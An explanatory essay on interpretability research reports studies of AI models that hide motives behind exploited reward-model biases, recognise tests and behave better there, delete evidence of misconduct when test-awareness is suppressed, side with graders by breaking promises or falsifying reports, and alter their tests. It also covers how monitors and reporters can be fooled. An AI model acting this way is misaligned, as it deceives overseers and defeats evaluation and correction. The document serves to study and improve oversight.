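Researchers who plant a secret in a model can check explanations of its behaviour against a known answer, which they lack in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these supposed biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind this behaviour.

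Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new method and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other tools for examining the model. The method's descriptions helped auditors recognise that odd habits, such as the one involving chocolate, had a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented research almost at once, and the descriptions made no further difference.

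This is good evidence that the method is useful for auditing. It is weaker evidence that the activations contained the motive, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation and had therefore been trained on the same invented documents. Some of the knowledge of reward-model biases in its descriptions may have come from that training rather than from the activations. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the motive, but it does matter for finding out what the model represented at a particular moment. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

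### Signs that a model recognises a test

Testers want to know whether a model would behave the same way in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the verbaliser's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

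To measure how common evaluation awareness is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another language model check the 50 descriptions. They counted a response as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses met this criterion in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

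| Material | Responses with at least one sign |
|---|---|
| Programming problems from SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai whose users had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

The 4 per cent in the third row represents two conversations out of 50, and both were about designing tests. The contrast between tests and ordinary use is therefore clear, but the percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If a fraction q of all descriptions referred to a test, and these were scattered at random, the share of responses with at least one among 50 would be

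1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

A result of 26 per cent would then require only about six such descriptions in a thousand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time, and they recommend using the rates only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

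The researchers also tested whether the rates change as they should. When they rewrote prompts from 11 tests to sound more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences could have been due to chance. One rewrite turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. Adding a direction for "being tested" to the activations raised the rate in all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This second result is less informative than it looks because they changed every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may have been describing the direction they added.

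These results show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but what it represents is harder to establish. Some descriptions of programming problems mentioned SWE-bench by name, but a model can recognise a well-known set of problems without representing that someone is judging its answers. The exam question and its rewritten version also differ in style, so the verbaliser could be reacting to that. The rates also don't show whether the model behaves differently as a result, and testing this requires an intervention.

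### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report on an earlier model, describes such an intervention. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as delete evidence of its own misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 per cent it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

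The researchers then suppressed directions in the model's activations that seemed to encode evaluation awareness. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few items on a long learned list. One of these features was for fake or suspicious content. The researchers found other directions by comparing the activations for statements such as "the Assistant is undergoing testing" with those for neutral statements. Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features by the same amount had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned testing and never led to misbehaviour.

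In one scenario, a compliance check was about to reveal that the model had been leaking company techniques to students. The unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not say that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, the model deleted the files. This suggests that evaluation awareness may influence behaviour even when the model does not mention it.

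The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent, and in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. In the original 100 scenarios, even with the most effective edits, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. So recognising a test probably explains some of the model's good behaviour, but not most of it.

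Anthropic considers several other explanations. The suppressed directions might encode something about ethics, although the statements used to find them did not mention good or bad behaviour. The edit might have impaired the model's reasoning, since in the example it deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Recognising a test might remind the model of its principles, so its good behaviour need not be an attempt to pass. In unaltered runs of an earlier version, these features' activity predicted misbehaviour only weakly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the representation can affect behaviour than that it usually does.

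Anthropic's later system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

### Whom the model serves

A language model might also represent what earns a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself, even if the model hasn't decided whether it is being tested. A language model that represents its grader is hard to recognise from its behaviour, because aiming for a high score and aiming to help the user usually lead to the same answer.

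Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about each. In one version of the experiment, they wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a disagreement about programming style. Half described a grader that prefers single quotation marks, and half described OpenAI leaders who prefer double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the result is

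R(grader prefers single, leaders double) − R(grader prefers double, leaders single).

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how language models behave, so the model had no example to imitate.

An earlier version of the test failed because its documents described only one side's preference, and models concluded that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues therefore described both sides' preferences in the documents. If the prompt had stated the preferences instead, a capable model might have recognised the statement as part of a test.

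The method was tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

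They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The models sided more with the grader at later stages, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The results changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, so the later models had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

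One test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
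|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In one example the researchers selected, the later model recalled that the leaders wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests on its code, and broke its promise.

This is strong evidence about use, because the late model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence also does not depend on anyone's description of the activations. It is weaker evidence about what the model represented beforehand, because the researchers supplied the beliefs themselves. Training on the documents may also have had side effects. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so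 often. Side effects that were the same at both stages could not explain why the gap grew, but the evidence comes from a single training run. If the method found no difference in a new model, it could mean that the model does not favour its grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks, where the models learned to alter the tests that checked their work. The researchers had no part in that training, and their documents did not mention this kind of cheating. On one question about programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15.

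Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that does not rely on planted beliefs, from another model, Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represented how easily it could cheat in a given training environment, and this representation became more distinct during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, as one would expect if it had been using that representation to score well.

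## What can still be seen as systems grow

Fredrik Linåker could read every number in the five concepts of a simulated robot. Researchers studying a large language model can usually explain at most part of what leads to a single answer. Larger systems are harder to understand for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. People may not have time to trace all the computation, and several parts of the network may do the same job. Observers may also not know the facts they would need to check the model, or may have no words for its concepts.

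### More steps than people can check

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues tested whether methods developed on small networks still worked on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied one narrow skill, choosing the letter that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The methods identified a small group of components that produced the letter. Working out what these components represented was harder. Some seemed to represent the answer's place in the list, such as "third item", but this explained only part of what they did when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

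Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a wider range of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it writes rhyming couplets. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that led the model to produce one token. The graphs connect active features from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and each link is an estimate of how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. The researchers worked backwards from the token, discarded weak links and grouped related features by hand.

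In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked "Dallas" to "Texas", and both "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Such a graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model output "Sacramento".

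The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model had done. Each graph includes "error nodes" for activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The graphs also hold fixed which earlier words the model attended to, so they do not explain why it attended to those words. In poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme only about half the time. In the other cases, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for it.

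When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, though checking it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts with only tens of words. Newer models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. At 90 minutes per token, tracing every step of a 5,000-token chain of reasoning would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

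Most of those tokens are routine, so researchers could save time by tracing only the ones that matter. In a post on research directions, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes one way to find them. Researchers let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the share of correct answers differs, the sentence affected the answer. This narrows the search, but the team says it still doesn't know how to identify the important steps reliably. Interventions are also harder on long chains of reasoning because a rerun often takes a completely different course.

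### Several mechanisms for one job

The graph for the Dallas prompt also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model apparently worked out the answer in two steps while also recalling it directly. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they investigated.

This makes interventions harder to interpret. For example, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit biases in reward models answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Features active for all kinds of recipes contributed more, as if training had also built in a simple habit of mentioning chocolate. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". The intervention showed that the bias features mattered, but someone relying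 on it alone might have concluded that they were the main cause.

Removing a part that matters can also have little effect. Suppose the robot in the grid world tracks the door in two separate groups of activations, and either is enough to guide its choice of route. Erasing only one group doesn't change the route, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the robot uses neither. The researcher can find both by erasing them together and then restoring each in turn.

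McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a language model recalling facts. When they disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads across ordinary text and found compensation in many later layers of several models. It was imperfect and noisy, varied in strength from head to head, and tended to hide the importance of components that other measures ranked as critical.

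Part of the explanation is a step called LayerNorm, which rescales a network's activations to a standard size. Suppose two components push towards the right answer with strengths of 3 and 1, and unrelated activity has a strength of 3 in a perpendicular direction. The total length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so after rescaling to a length of 1, the push towards the answer is 4/5 = 0.8. Without the stronger component, the length is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and the push is 0.32. If the scale had stayed at 1/5, the push would have been 0.2. The remaining component therefore appears to compensate for the missing one, although its own output hasn't changed.

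In other cases, components lower the probability of the model's own answer. In sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, some attention heads copy the right name to the output while others make that name less likely. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), removing the copying heads activates backup heads and also weakens the suppressing effect of the others. Both changes reduce the effect of the removal, but only the backup heads take over the removed heads' work. The paper treats each removal as a dose whose size depends on whether researchers set an activation to zero or to its average.

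Small networks have backup mechanisms too, but finding them takes longer in large networks. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs to test. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough, because a mechanism may have more than one backup. Researchers can shorten the search by removing known components and checking which others then matter more.

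### When people cannot check the answer

Even with faster tracing, researchers need something to compare the results with. They can build a probe for the Othello board because anyone who knows the rules can work out where the discs are and label them. Such labels become harder to get as models take on tasks that people cannot check.

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond, while a camera shows people what is happening inside. The system contains a model that predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good.

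A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond, but the model may have to represent the theft to predict that video in detail. The people in charge want to find out from the model whether the diamond is really there.

Developers could train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions from the predictive model's activations, using cases in which people can tell what happened. But a reporter that translates what the model represents would do no better on those cases than one that works out what a person watching the video would believe.

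| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reporter: is the diamond there? | Imitating reporter: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only when people are fooled, and people cannot supply correct labels for those cases. If someone labels them "yes" and includes them anyway, the training data will favour the imitating reporter. A probe trained only on moments when the door and its light agree has the same problem, except that a researcher can always check the door.

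One remedy is to favour the simpler reporter, in the hope that translating is simpler than imitating a person. This may work while the model's concepts resemble ours. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that it could fail for a model that represents the world very differently, because the translation might then be more complicated than a model of human judgement. Another remedy is to give people better instruments or AI assistants so that they can label harder cases. They could then detect more thefts, but some may still escape them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, and every approach they considered in their report had a counterexample.

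This argument concerns what training permits and doesn't establish how often training would produce an imitating reporter. Researchers can study the question on a smaller scale by training a reporter on labels from people with limited information, then testing it on cases where the researchers know more. If the reporter answers correctly where those people would have been wrong, it is probably using information from the model. That result would be reassuring only for cases similar to those tested.

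The problem already affects tools for reading language models. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can give false descriptions of a model's activations, even though the descriptions must help rebuild those activations, a safeguard that Christiano, Cotra and Xu's basic reporter lacks.

Monitors face a similar difficulty. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models earn a high score by cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. To train or test any such probe, someone has to recognise examples of cheating. The probe might also detect subtler cheating, but people who can't recognise that cheating themselves would find it hard to confirm that the probe was right.

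### Concepts without a human name

A model may represent even known facts in terms that people do not use. For example, MuZero's hidden state need not correspond to anything a player would name.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such concepts to people in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play its search selected from those it rejected. To check that a direction was more than a coincidence, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this training made the weaker version play more like AlphaZero in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that described human games as well as they described AlphaZero's own.

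Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

People may be able to learn from a concept before anyone has named it. The evidence is limited, since the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may also have improved their scores by finding another way to choose the same moves, without acquiring AlphaZero's concept. The method also required some of the world's best players as pupils and a game in which good moves can be recognised. For auditing a model, examples that an expert can learn from are still less useful than knowing what the model represents.

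Nameless concepts may be less common than some researchers feared. The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarises two studies by Goodfire of individual neurons, the units inside a network's layers. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the models' prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single identifiable function, and automatically written descriptions helped predict when they would be active. It is unclear whether these results hold for leading companies' models whose designs are secret. Each neuron is also only one part of a computation, and describing it may reveal little about how thousands of neurons work together.

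### Why two leading teams changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. The team would instead choose problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and judge its methods by whether they solved them. It was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. Another reason the team gave was self-repair, which prevents interventions from producing clean results.

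The team's experience with sparse autoencoders influenced the decision. The team had spent much of 2024 making their reconstructions more accurate, but this did not show how useful the autoencoders were, and it learned more by testing them on tasks. The researchers had expected detectors based on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods such as linear probes work better.

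The Google DeepMind team's favourite example is the suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A direction found by comparing a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as features from a sparse autoencoder, and finding it didn't require understanding the whole model. The team presents the misbehaviour that followed as what the tests would have shown if the model had not recognised them. Anthropic's own report left other explanations open, and the team acknowledges elsewhere in its post that side effects of such an edit are hard to rule out.

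The change also lowers the standard of proof. Showing that a model never deceives anyone would require an account of everything it might do. Google DeepMind would rather investigate one suspicious action, such as a model putting a security flaw into important code, and ask whether the model was scheming or confused. A partial understanding of the model can provide enough evidence for that, but only once someone has noticed the action.

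Nanda, who leads the team, considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. The team itself does not want everyone to abandon this original goal, and allows that it might succeed with more time and investment. A stronger objection to the change is that important scientific ideas often come from curiosity, before anyone knows how they will be useful. A field that judges every project by a near-term task might never make the discovery that would explain large models. Google DeepMind allows open-ended exploration, but wants researchers to check after a short period, ideally two weeks, whether it has been productive.

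A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said it was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and partial answers had become more urgent. After several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, people wanted to know why the models had acted as they did.

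Lindsey also expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Monitors that inspect activations could partly compensate for this.

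According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text has proved easier than fully explaining mechanisms, and Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that do this translation. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Monitors need to be very reliable partly because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a million responses, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will catch nine dangerous responses and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Google DeepMind therefore suggests using probes, which take little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, to decide which cases need more intensive investigation. This leaves people with fewer false alarms to handle, but the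 later checks never see the dangerous response that the probe missed.

### Help from more capable models

Larger models may be easier to interpret in some respects. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If a large model uses one general concept where a small one uses several narrow ones, researchers may have fewer mechanisms to explain for the same range of behaviour.

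Tools for reading activations are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, revise a method that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original method averages information from many positions in many texts, and some of these add mostly noise. The new version groups the activations and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. They report, as an early result, that it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original in their tests.

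The largest gain may come from having AI systems do the analysis. An agent that traced a circuit in minutes could examine thousands of prompts and search for backup mechanisms. People could check its explanations by testing their predictions. For example, an explanation of the Dallas prompt predicts what the model will output if someone replaces "Texas" with "California". A simple program can run the experiment and count how often such predictions are correct.

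A correct prediction is much weaker evidence when two explanations predict the same thing, as the two reporters do in every case people can check. Automation therefore helps most when the difficulty is the amount of work, and less when nobody knows the right answer. An AI assistant might still help by finding evidence of a theft that people could then verify.

An agent's behaviour can also reveal more about its model as the agent becomes more capable. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of agents that reliably achieve longer goals reveal a more accurate model. But the observer has to describe each goal using states that people can define, so this method would not reveal a concept that nobody had thought to include in a goal.

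### Building a readable model from the start

Some researchers propose designing agents with world models that people can read, as Holland and Goodman did with their small robots. Two such proposals for powerful systems use the model for different purposes.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One component would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. Instead of relying on its favourite theory, the system would weigh them all:

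P(answer | question, data) = Σ_T P(answer | question, T) · P(T | data),

where T stands for each theory in turn. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the door in the grid world controls the light and 0.3 to the theory that the light controls the door. Someone asks whether the light will still go off if a person shuts the door by hand. The answer is yes under the first theory and no under the second, so the system gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. A person could read both theories and see what the answer depends on. Such a system could also estimate the risk of an action that another AI agent wants to take, and block the action if the risk is too high.

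In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combine a world model with a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable and a verifier that checks the agent against both. The agent's policy can remain opaque as long as the verifier can prove, for example, that the chance of an unacceptable outcome in the world model is at most ε. How much protection this gives depends on the model. If the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most δ, then

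true chance of an unacceptable outcome ≤ ε + δ.

Proving mathematically that ε is one in a million helps little if δ could be one in a hundred, and only evidence about the world can limit δ.

The main objection to the readable model is that people cannot write down everything a powerful agent needs to know. A neural network would probably have to learn much of it, and that network may be as opaque as MuZero's. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and rank world models by how much assurance they provide, with black-box simulators near the bottom and models that human experts have fully audited much higher.

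If a theory is short and its terms have clear meanings, people can check it without understanding how a network found it, just as they can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. But a theory detailed enough to run a power grid or a laboratory might be too long for anyone to read, and naming a variable does not guarantee its meaning. A variable called "diamond is in the vault" could track only whether the camera shows a diamond. Its predictions would be right until someone put a picture in front of the camera. Auditors would therefore have to test what the variable represents, as they would with a pattern of activations, though they would at least know where to look and which claim to test.

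Requiring a system to express everything it learns in human terms might also reduce its performance. Guei and colleagues made MuZero's hidden states easier to decode without noticeably lowering its scores in Breakout, which is a little evidence that greater readability need not reduce performance. Google DeepMind sees some progress on networks that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.
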